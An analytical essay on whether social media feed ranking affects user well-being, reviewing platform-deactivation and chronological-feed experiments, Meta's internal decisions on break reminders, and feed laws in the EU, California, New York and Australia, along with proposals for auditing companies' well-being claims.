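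In 2018, Facebook employees suggested a public audit of features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications about likes (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*). They thought such features might promote "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors" and lower well-being. According to a related document, the audit could improve well-being, but teams should consider the possible loss of engagement. Meta never carried out the audit. Its spokeswoman, Liza Crenshaw, said that other research had informed changes such as parental controls and a default setting that pauses teenagers' notifications overnight.

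George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, gave the most useful testimony for judging Zuckerberg's claim. He told a jury in Oakland in August 2026 that about two in every 1,000 teenage users had used the app's features for limiting excessive use, including a reminder to take a break. According to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026), he said Instagram considered turning the reminder on by default but decided against it because it expected its core metrics to fall. Several levels of managers would have had to explain the drop to their superiors. At the same trial, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the platform's safety record and objected to the emphasis on the low usage figures (Associated Press, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026). Meta denies the states' allegations.

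Zuckerberg also denied in court that he tries to maximise how long people use Meta's platforms each month. He acknowledged that the company had tried to increase time spent in the past, and Block and Sulkin (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* that Mosseri once made teenagers' total time on Instagram a company goal. Even without such a goal, a team can still reject a protective feature because it reduces sessions or daily users.

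### Whether well-being pays

The four cases support a narrower claim than Zuckerberg's. Clickbait and tabloid-style videos seem to reduce users' activity in the long run, so a company that plans that far ahead has a commercial reason to demote them. None of the cases shows that a measured improvement in general well-being led to more use or more revenue. Two measured well-being and found no general improvement. The other two had favourable long-term business results but did not report general well-being.

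A company also can't use long-term activity as a substitute for measuring well-being. People may return more often because the service has become more useful to them, or because they have formed a habit they would like to break. A late-night viewer who stops watching at midnight may be better off for years without ever making up the lost watch time. An effective break reminder has the same commercial drawback, because it is meant to reduce use of the app.

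The available cases are probably also more favourable than is typical. YouTube had to keep the demotion in place for three months to learn that its loss would reverse. If Volichenko's account is right, Instagram rejected the default break reminder because of the losses it expected, so nobody found out whether those losses would have lasted or whether teenagers would have slept better.

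## Experiments that remove the platform or its algorithm

Facebook and Instagram found no change in general well-being when they altered their products and surveyed users afterwards. The alterations may have been too small, or feeds may have little effect on well-being. Researchers have tried to measure how much feeds affect well-being by paying people to leave a service or by giving them a feed that shows the newest posts first.

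### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). The researchers paid $102 to a random group of those who would accept less, and checked the group's public profiles about four times a day to confirm that the accounts stayed deactivated. The control group took only a 24-hour break.

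The people who left scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of subjective well-being. Life satisfaction improved most, by 0.12 SD (from about 12.3 to 12.8 on a scale with a maximum of 21). Answers to daily text messages asking people how they felt at that moment did not differ significantly, so the evidence is weaker for momentary feeling than for people's judgements of the past four weeks. Those who left also knew less about the news (0.19 SD) and held less polarised political views (0.16 SD). Someone who defines well-being as the health of a community would have to weigh the loss of knowledge against the drop in polarisation.

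Two of the same researchers led a much larger study in partnership with Meta in 2020, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered some of them $150 to leave the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to leave for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore had an offer to leave, and the periods differed by five weeks.

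| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Overall improvement | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Happiness | 0.08 SD | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression (improvement) | 0.09 SD | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety (improvement) | 0.10 SD | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| Where the time went | Mostly offline, by people's own account | About three-quarters to other apps | All to other apps |

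The plausible range for the 2020 Facebook estimate is roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD, so the two Facebook results are compatible. The Instagram result is less certain. It was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers' planned correction for testing 61 outcomes. Even the Facebook effect would move the median person only to about the 52nd percentile. That effect is a little over a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which the researchers put at 0.27 SD.

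Experiments are worth running here because simple comparisons between heavy and light users can be badly wrong. In the 2018 data, such a comparison gave an estimated effect of about 0.23 SD, more than twice the experimental result, perhaps partly because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

The last row of the table matters for feed design. In 2020, about a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day but spent about as long on their phones as before. If leaving Instagram did make people feel better, the reason can't be extra time offline and must be some difference between Instagram and the apps they opened instead, such as what those apps show or how people use them.

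The effects also seemed to vary between groups. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for young men and for older people of both sexes were less than half as large. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences on Instagram fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The Instagram differences are consistent with the company's own finding that teenage girls report more negative comparison than boys, but they need a replication designed to test them.

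The 2018 experiment found little evidence that Facebook is better for "active" users, who post and comment, than for people who mostly scroll. Facebook relied on that distinction when it changed its feed in 2018 to favour meaningful social interactions, so the finding is another reason to doubt that more comments mean greater well-being.

Both studies depend on volunteers. Fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw an invitation to the 2020 experiment completed it, and everyone in it had agreed to quit for $25 a week. The people who rely most on a service probably stayed out, so quitting may do less for the average user than it did for these participants. The timing could also have affected the results, because elections are stressful. However, the 2020 study found no significant difference in effects between more and less politically engaged people.

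### Using quitting as a benchmark

A sensible starting estimate of the most that a better feed could achieve is 0.06 or 0.09 SD, but this can be wrong for several reasons.

Quitting a platform removes its benefits along with its harms. Suppose a platform lowers a typical user's well-being by 0.20 SD through quarrels and envy, and raises it by 0.14 SD through friends and jokes. Quitting would raise their well-being by 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 SD. A new ranking that halved the harm and kept all of the benefit would raise it by 0.10 SD, more than quitting would.

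The average may also combine people who gain with people who lose. About 80 percent of those who left Facebook in 2018 said it had been good for them. But one participant, a self-described introvert who used Facebook for much of their social life, felt "very cut off". If leaving helps half of users by 0.20 SD and hurts the other half by 0.08 SD, the average gain is again 0.06 SD. A feed that helped the first half as much as leaving does, without hurting the second, would raise average well-being by 0.10 SD.

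Someone who leaves Instagram for TikTok exchanges one ranked feed for another, so the experiment can't detect harms that the two share, even though improving both feeds could reduce them. The experiments also lasted only four to six weeks, while a feed can affect someone for years. In 2018 the effects on the text-message answers showed no clear trend from week to week, which gives no reason to expect them to grow, but four weeks is a short time to detect a trend.

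One experiment has already produced an effect larger in size than the benchmark, but it was harmful. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users, which worsened their mental-health scores by 0.15 SD.

Still, most ranking changes will probably fall well short of these possibilities. No ranker can separate harmful posts from helpful ones as neatly as in the invented examples, and the models that predict users' survey answers are often weak. If a new ranking helped users a third as much as leaving Facebook did in 2020, its effect would be 0.02 SD, and a company would need about 39,000 survey respondents in each group to detect it. The deactivation results are most useful for planning experiments in this way.

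### Switching the ranking off

A chronological feed is a smaller intervention than deactivation. People keep their accounts and friends, but the platform no longer orders posts by how they are likely to react. Some critics want platforms to switch to chronological feeds, and some laws require platforms to offer them.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election, as part of the same partnership with Meta. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed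 audiences.

Chronological feeds did not significantly change people's political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes. The researchers had expected people with these feeds to know less about the campaign, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The paper's abstract supports the claim that ranking keeps people on a service, but it gives no result for how removing ranking affects their well-being.

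Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the study did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm around the election. If they are right, part of the study compared a chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

An experiment on X did measure well-being. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran it without the company's help in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm off and switching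 it on separately.

Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being. People who gave up the ranked feed scored 0.01 SD worse than those who kept it, and the published figures imply a plausible range of about 0.05 SD worse to 0.03 SD better. People who switched the algorithm on scored 0.03 SD worse, with a wider range of about 0.10 SD worse to 0.04 SD better because fewer people had started on the chronological feed. These estimates include the roughly 15 percent of participants who said they had not kept to their assigned tab, so the effects of actually switching could be somewhat larger in either direction.

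The first range is narrow enough to make it unlikely that turning off X's ranking would help its users as much as leaving Facebook helped people in 2020. The second is too wide to show that the algorithm is harmless to people who are new to it.

Engagement followed a similar pattern. It rose by 0.14 SD among people who switched the algorithm on. It fell by 0.06 SD among people who switched it off, but this fall was not quite statistically significant.

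Differences in content may help explain why switching the algorithm off did not make people happier. News outlets supplied about 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the ranked one. Entertainment accounts supplied 42 percent and 52 percent, and political activists 22 percent and 27 percent. The chronological feed therefore replaces some posts from entertainment accounts and activists with news. That may leave readers better informed, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to improve their mood.

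The algorithm also has some influence on chronological feeds. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their political opinions became more conservative by 0.12 SD on an overall index. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts it introduced. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning it off changed so little, though they can't rule out that people who choose a chronological feed simply react differently.

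The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues treated the chronological feed as a baseline for people's own choices. But if the algorithm had already shaped whom participants followed, the audit may have understated the algorithm's total influence.

Little evidence supports requiring chronological feeds to improve well-being. The one direct test found no benefit, and on Facebook and Instagram the switch increased exposure to untrustworthy sources. Chronological order is also a ranking rule, and it favours whoever posts most often. The stronger argument for it is that it reduces use, at least on Meta's services, and many people use these apps more than they want to. That is a good reason to offer the option and make it easy to keep, but time limits address the same problem without changing what people see.

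Neither experiment covers a service like TikTok, where most of what people watch comes from accounts they don't follow and a chronological feed would be almost a different product.

### When everyone else stays

Like the companies' own tests, these experiments changed the service for only a small number of people, so they don't measure what would happen if it changed for everyone.

Creators are the clearest example. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so creators learn what spreads and gradually change what is available to everyone. On this view, ranking could seriously damage the supply of information even if its effects on individual readers are small. The article is a commentary on misinformation, but the argument applies equally to posts that make people angry or envious. Some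 evidence for it comes from the Polish party whose team blamed Facebook's 2018 ranking for the party's shift to negative posts.

Suppose 30 percent of the posts available on a service are angry, and its algorithm raises their share in people's feeds to 40 percent. A participant who switches to a chronological feed sees 30 percent, so the experiment measures a difference of 10 percentage points. If the company turned the algorithm off for everyone, angry posts would no longer get extra exposure, and creators might make fewer of them, reducing their share of available posts to 20 percent. The algorithm's full effect would then be 20 points, twice what the experiment measured.

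The adjustment could also make things worse. If a service had only chronological feeds, creators would benefit from posting as often as possible, and users might have to scroll past ten trivial updates to find one from a friend.

Someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay misses birthdays and the group conversations that continue there. If all their friends left too, those conversations would move elsewhere. The deactivation studies acknowledge this limit, and Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues consider their results most relevant to individuals deciding about their own use.

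It may also help to explain why people in the 2018 experiment wanted a lot of money to leave Facebook, even though they felt slightly better without it. Weighted to match American Facebook users, the median price for four weeks away was $100 and the mean was $180. Multiplied by 172 million users, the mean implies that Facebook provided $31 billion of benefit over four weeks. Spending four weeks away reduced the price people asked for the next four by at most 14 percent, so most of the price did not come from a misjudgement that a short break could correct.

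One explanation is that people want things from Facebook other than happiness, such as news or a place to organise. Another is that the price reflects what people would lose by being the only one to leave. Economists including Leonardo Bursztyn call this a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that nobody used it.

In a hypothetical class, each student values an evening at 4 points if everyone is on the app, 2 points if they alone are off it, and 6 points if nobody is on it. No student will quit the app alone, because they would lose 2 points. A researcher who offers money to one student at a time will conclude that the app is worth 2 points to each of them. Yet if the app disappeared, every student would gain 2 points. In a trap like this, adding up individual prices, as the $31 billion figure does, can make a loss look like a benefit.

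Researchers can look for such a trap by asking people how much money they would need to quit a platform on their own, and how much they would need, or would pay, to quit if everyone they know quit too. The 2018 experiment measured only the first amount. It therefore can't show whether Facebook's users were trapped, but it does show that a high price doesn't prove they were better off with Facebook.

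Facebook opened to entire American colleges, one after another, in 2004 and 2005, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered dates to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report that that study found a decline of 0.085 SD, about 40 percent larger than the improvement among people who left Facebook in 2020. The larger effect is consistent with friends' use adding to the harm, but the students were also younger than the 2020 participants, and the service was very different. Facebook had no news feed at that time, so feed ranking did not cause the decline.

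A platform could run a similar test by changing the feed for everyone in some towns and comparing them with towns where it stayed the same. This would need more people than assigning users individually, because residents of the same town resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in well-being that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 69,000 people in each group instead of 6,300, or 69 towns per group. That is feasible for a large platform, and the test would capture most of the effects that pass between friends. It would still miss much of how creators would respond, because someone who makes videos for a national audience won't change them for 69 towns.

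## Who chooses the target and who checks it

A large platform could already run the town experiment, but it would also choose the survey question, decide whether to publish the results and profit from favorable ones. Users, outside feed developers or governments could choose the target instead. Each has different knowledge and interests.

### Four possible choosers

The company has the most complete record of what people do on its service, and nobody else can easily run experiments on its ranking. But it earns more when people use the service more, so it has a commercial reason to improve their well-being only where doing so is also profitable. If the former Instagram employee who testified in Oakland is right, this incentive is why teenagers had to find the break reminder themselves. A company can also try several definitions of well-being and announce whichever one its feed improves.

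The case for letting users choose the target is that they know what they came for and what they regret, and they live with the results. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, also leaves the choice to users. "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them," he said of his government's new feed law, according to The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. However, few people change their settings, and nobody can feel an effect of 0.05 SD in their own life, because ordinary good and bad days hide it. Users also can't escape a collective trap by acting alone.

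An outside provider could build feeds for people with particular needs, as Bluesky already allows. A charity for people with eating disorders, for example, probably knows more about the harm from weight-loss videos than a ranking team does. But providers would gain fees, advertising revenue or influence, so some would chase engagement too. They would also need to read posts by a user's friends to rank a private feed, and those friends never agreed to that. Users would find it hard to pick a good provider because they can't feel small effects on their well-being.

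The state can compel companies to hand over data, and it can change a default for everyone at once, which might break a collective trap. It also has its own interests, including an interest in quieting its critics. A state that sets a single target imposes one account of a good life on people who disagree about what that is, and it may be slow to correct a mistake.

A reasonable arrangement would let companies propose targets and users choose among feeds, while the law would require companies to measure the results honestly. Current law does part of this, but much of it regulates the design of feeds instead.

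### Duties to assess and bans on designs

A duty to assess well-being lets companies choose how to design their feeds but requires evidence of the effects. A ban on a particular design is easier to enforce because regulators don't need that evidence, but for the same reason it can prohibit feeds that do people good.

| Law | Duty to assess | Rule about feeds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly, including serious harm to mental well-being | One option without profiling | In force for the largest platforms since 2023 |
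| California's SB 976 | None for well-being | No "addictive feed" for minors without a parent's consent | Appeals court let most of it stand in 2025; age checks due from January 2027 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | None for well-being | The same | Ban starts 180 days after final rules; state proposed rules in September 2025 |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Yearly, for risks of harm | A choice of default feed | Passed in November 2026; takes effect after 12 months |

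The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess several kinds of risk every year, including "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The companies must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish versions of their reports. They don't have to improve users' well-being or survey users, so a company can meet much of the duty by carefully describing risks and safeguards.

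Enforcement may make the duty more demanding. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender could harm users' well-being. The EU has also been investigating claims that Meta's products are addictive to children, according to Bloomberg's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026).

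Article 38 also requires the same large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. This version could rank posts by date, popularity or a quality score. Analysts told The Straits Times that platforms had got around the rule, for example by making the option hard to find. In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling.

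The California and New York laws define an "addictive feed" roughly as any feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The definition doesn't require evidence that the feed is hard to stop using. It would probably cover a feed that used a teenager's survey answers to learn which videos left her feeling worse, but not an endless list of the country's most-clicked videos. A state that wanted to encourage ranking for well-being would need an exception for feeds with good evidence that they improve it.

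### Australia's choice of default

Australia's Parliament passed its law on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate, as Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reported. According to the government's announcement, *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), the law requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations or shows the friends and creators they follow.

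The government's description does not specify the order of posts, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, calls this a switch to chronological defaults. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that a platform could still rank the posts from followed accounts as it likes. The main gain over a "Following" tab is that the choice should persist when someone reopens the app. The law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls work, and her department has been consulting on those rules.

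Campaigners had wanted personalised recommendations to stay off unless users asked for them. The government did not go that far, although most of the experts in The Straits Times' report thought that would have been better. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor at Monash University, doubted that many people would opt out, because they are so used to the default settings. Instagram's like-count figures support her view, but a notice that forces a choice should reach more people than a hidden setting. Brancatisano's *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* reports that the campaign has since moved to the UK, where the government responded by pointing to its planned social media ban for under-16s.

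The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) combined a duty to assess risks with a ban on certain features for children. Providers would have to identify foreseeable risks of harm and the design features behind them at least once a year, and record how well they expected their safeguards to work and why. The draft itself classed certain features, including endless feeds and recommenders, as having "negative behavioural impacts", and social media services would have to keep these from operating for children under 16. It defined a recommender as anything that selects material using information associated with a user's account. Read literally, that covers a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is such information.

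The final law seems to require more reporting than the draft, which required platforms to submit an assessment only when the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked for one. According to *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026), platforms must now submit one at least once a year and notify regulators before making significant changes that could create new risks. The duty is still narrower than the European one. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom, so it would mostly leave out community well-being.

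### What lawsuits can settle

Courts have forced the release of much of the evidence about what platforms knew, and they can punish a harmful design before a legislature acts. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* notes that in March 2026, a California jury found against YouTube and Meta over platform designs that were dangerous for young people. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states. Bloomberg reports that the deal also requires Meta to limit how long young people can scroll and to stop them from turning off certain safety settings without a parent's consent.

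In a settlement, a company can agree to rules that a legislature could not impose. The appeals court that let most of California's law stand blocked the law's requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, treating it as a restriction on the content of speech. Meta's proposed settlement would ban like counts on minors' posts. But neither a verdict nor a settlement of this kind sets a well-being target, and a company can keep every promise about scrolling time without learning whether teenagers feel better.

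Australia's law will let people sue platforms directly for breaches that cause them loss or damage, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. These cases may be hard to win where the harm is a small average effect, because an experiment can show that a feed lowered average well-being among a million users without showing that it harmed the person suing.

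### Making companies measure

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group, is the most developed proposal for measurement. Its target is "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match what people want for themselves when they deliberate and look ahead. This is close to the considered-preferences account of well-being. The report recommends that platforms disclose the metrics they use to judge long-term value and to reward product teams. It also recommends that platforms let users choose among ranking systems, including one built for long-term value, and make such a system the default for minors.

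The group also wants platforms to keep some users in holdouts for a year or more and publish the combined results. This would reveal reversals like those at Facebook and YouTube, which short tests missed. A large company could do this easily. If a fifth of users answer a survey after a year, each group needs about 31,500 people to get the 6,300 answers needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. But a holdout measures only the effect of changes made after it began. If the old feed was already harming people, both groups are harmed, and the company could truthfully report no difference between them.

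Outside researchers could check the results if they had the company's data. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let approved researchers apply for internal data from the largest platforms to study the risks the law covers. Australia's draft also gave approved academics access to data for online safety research, according to Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*.

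Access to data helps only if someone has collected it, and a company that must disclose its findings has a reason not to survey users about their well-being. Disclosure rules should therefore come with a duty to measure it. Regulators may already have some of the powers they need. The UK's Online Safety Act requires some of the most widely used services to publish annual transparency reports, and Ofcom's *Our consultation on transparency notices to improve online safety* explains that the regulator decides what to ask each service. The Australian Government's draft would let the eSafety Commissioner set metrics for risk assessments and make companies report against them. A commissioner could try to ask for survey results from a year-long holdout, though a company might argue that a duty about harm doesn't cover general well-being.

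### What an auditor would need to see

Suppose a company announces that its new feed raised life satisfaction by 0.03 SD, with 20,000 respondents in each group. The standard error is about 0.01, so the plausible range is roughly 0.01 to 0.05 and the result looks solid. To believe it, an auditor would need at least the following:

1. A plan dated before the results, with the exact question, the main outcome, the day of measurement and the subgroups. Without it, the company could have picked the best of several surveys.
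2. A record of how the company assigned users and what each group received, including notifications and advertisements. Fewer notifications at night could explain the gain even if the ranking did nothing.
3. The number of people asked in each group, as well as the number who answered. Suppose 1,000 unhappy users quit the new feed before the survey, leaving 19,000 respondents, and their life satisfaction was 1 SD below the old group's average. Counting them would turn the gain of 0.03 SD into a loss of about 0.02.
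4. Every comparable test from the same period, so that the company can't announce one lucky result and leave out the rest.
5. Proof that the survey question did not help to train the ranker, since the company could otherwise have optimised for the answer.
6. Results for the groups most likely to suffer, such as the most exposed 5 percent, with their margins of error.

The ranking code would not be enough to check whether a feed improves well-being, even with the weights that X left out of its 2025 release, because the code contains no data on how people felt.

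An auditor could go further and survey the company's randomly assigned groups with its own question. The platform could send each user a survey link with a random code, so the auditor would learn which feed a respondent had but not their name. A company would find this much harder to game than a review of its own survey. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act instead check whether a platform has met its legal obligations.

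### Objections to outside control

Opponents of Australia's law object mostly on free-expression grounds. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "an attack on free speech", and the US ambassador warned that vague harms and large fines could lead platforms to remove lawful material. That risk is real when a company faces a heavy penalty for leaving material up and none for taking it down. The objection is much weaker against a choice of default feed, which removes nothing and leaves the decision to the user, or against a duty to publish survey results.

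In the United States, the objection is also constitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform engages in protected expression when it curates a feed by its own content standards, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A law requiring platforms to rank for well-being would probably be harder to defend than one requiring them to measure it. Disclosure rules are also vulnerable, since an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they handle categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish answers to a neutral question about life satisfaction should be easier to defend, because it wouldn't make the company take a position on controversial content.

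A related worry is that governments will use well-being to steer what people see. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia complains that the draft left too much power with the communications minister. The draft did let her add new kinds of harmful material and design features after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner. Albanese replied that the feed choice is "not about giving government control". His reply answers the complaint about feeds but doesn't address the minister's power to define harm. Parliament could reduce that risk by setting the categories in the law itself. A regulator could also require companies to name a well-being target and report on it, without choosing the target for them.

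Companies will also try to look good on whatever metric they must report. They could survey people straight after a pleasant video, or drop a question once its results get worse. A survey run by an outsider at random times would prevent the simplest tricks, especially if it kept some questions fixed and added new ones to catch outcomes companies had neglected.

Small services have the strongest complaint about cost. A forum that can get only 500 answers per group can't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.18 SD, which is larger than any average effect a feed is likely to have, so it would learn almost nothing from a yearly experiment. Australia's draft allowed exemptions for services that pose little risk or have few Australian users, and it let providers weigh the cost of a safeguard against the danger. But GeekRadar notes that the maximum penalty is the greater of A$109.2 million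 and 5 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of A$20 million could in theory be fined more than five times that amount, although a court would set the actual figure. A duty to run holdouts should apply only to services large enough to learn something from them, and smaller ones could pool their users in a shared study.
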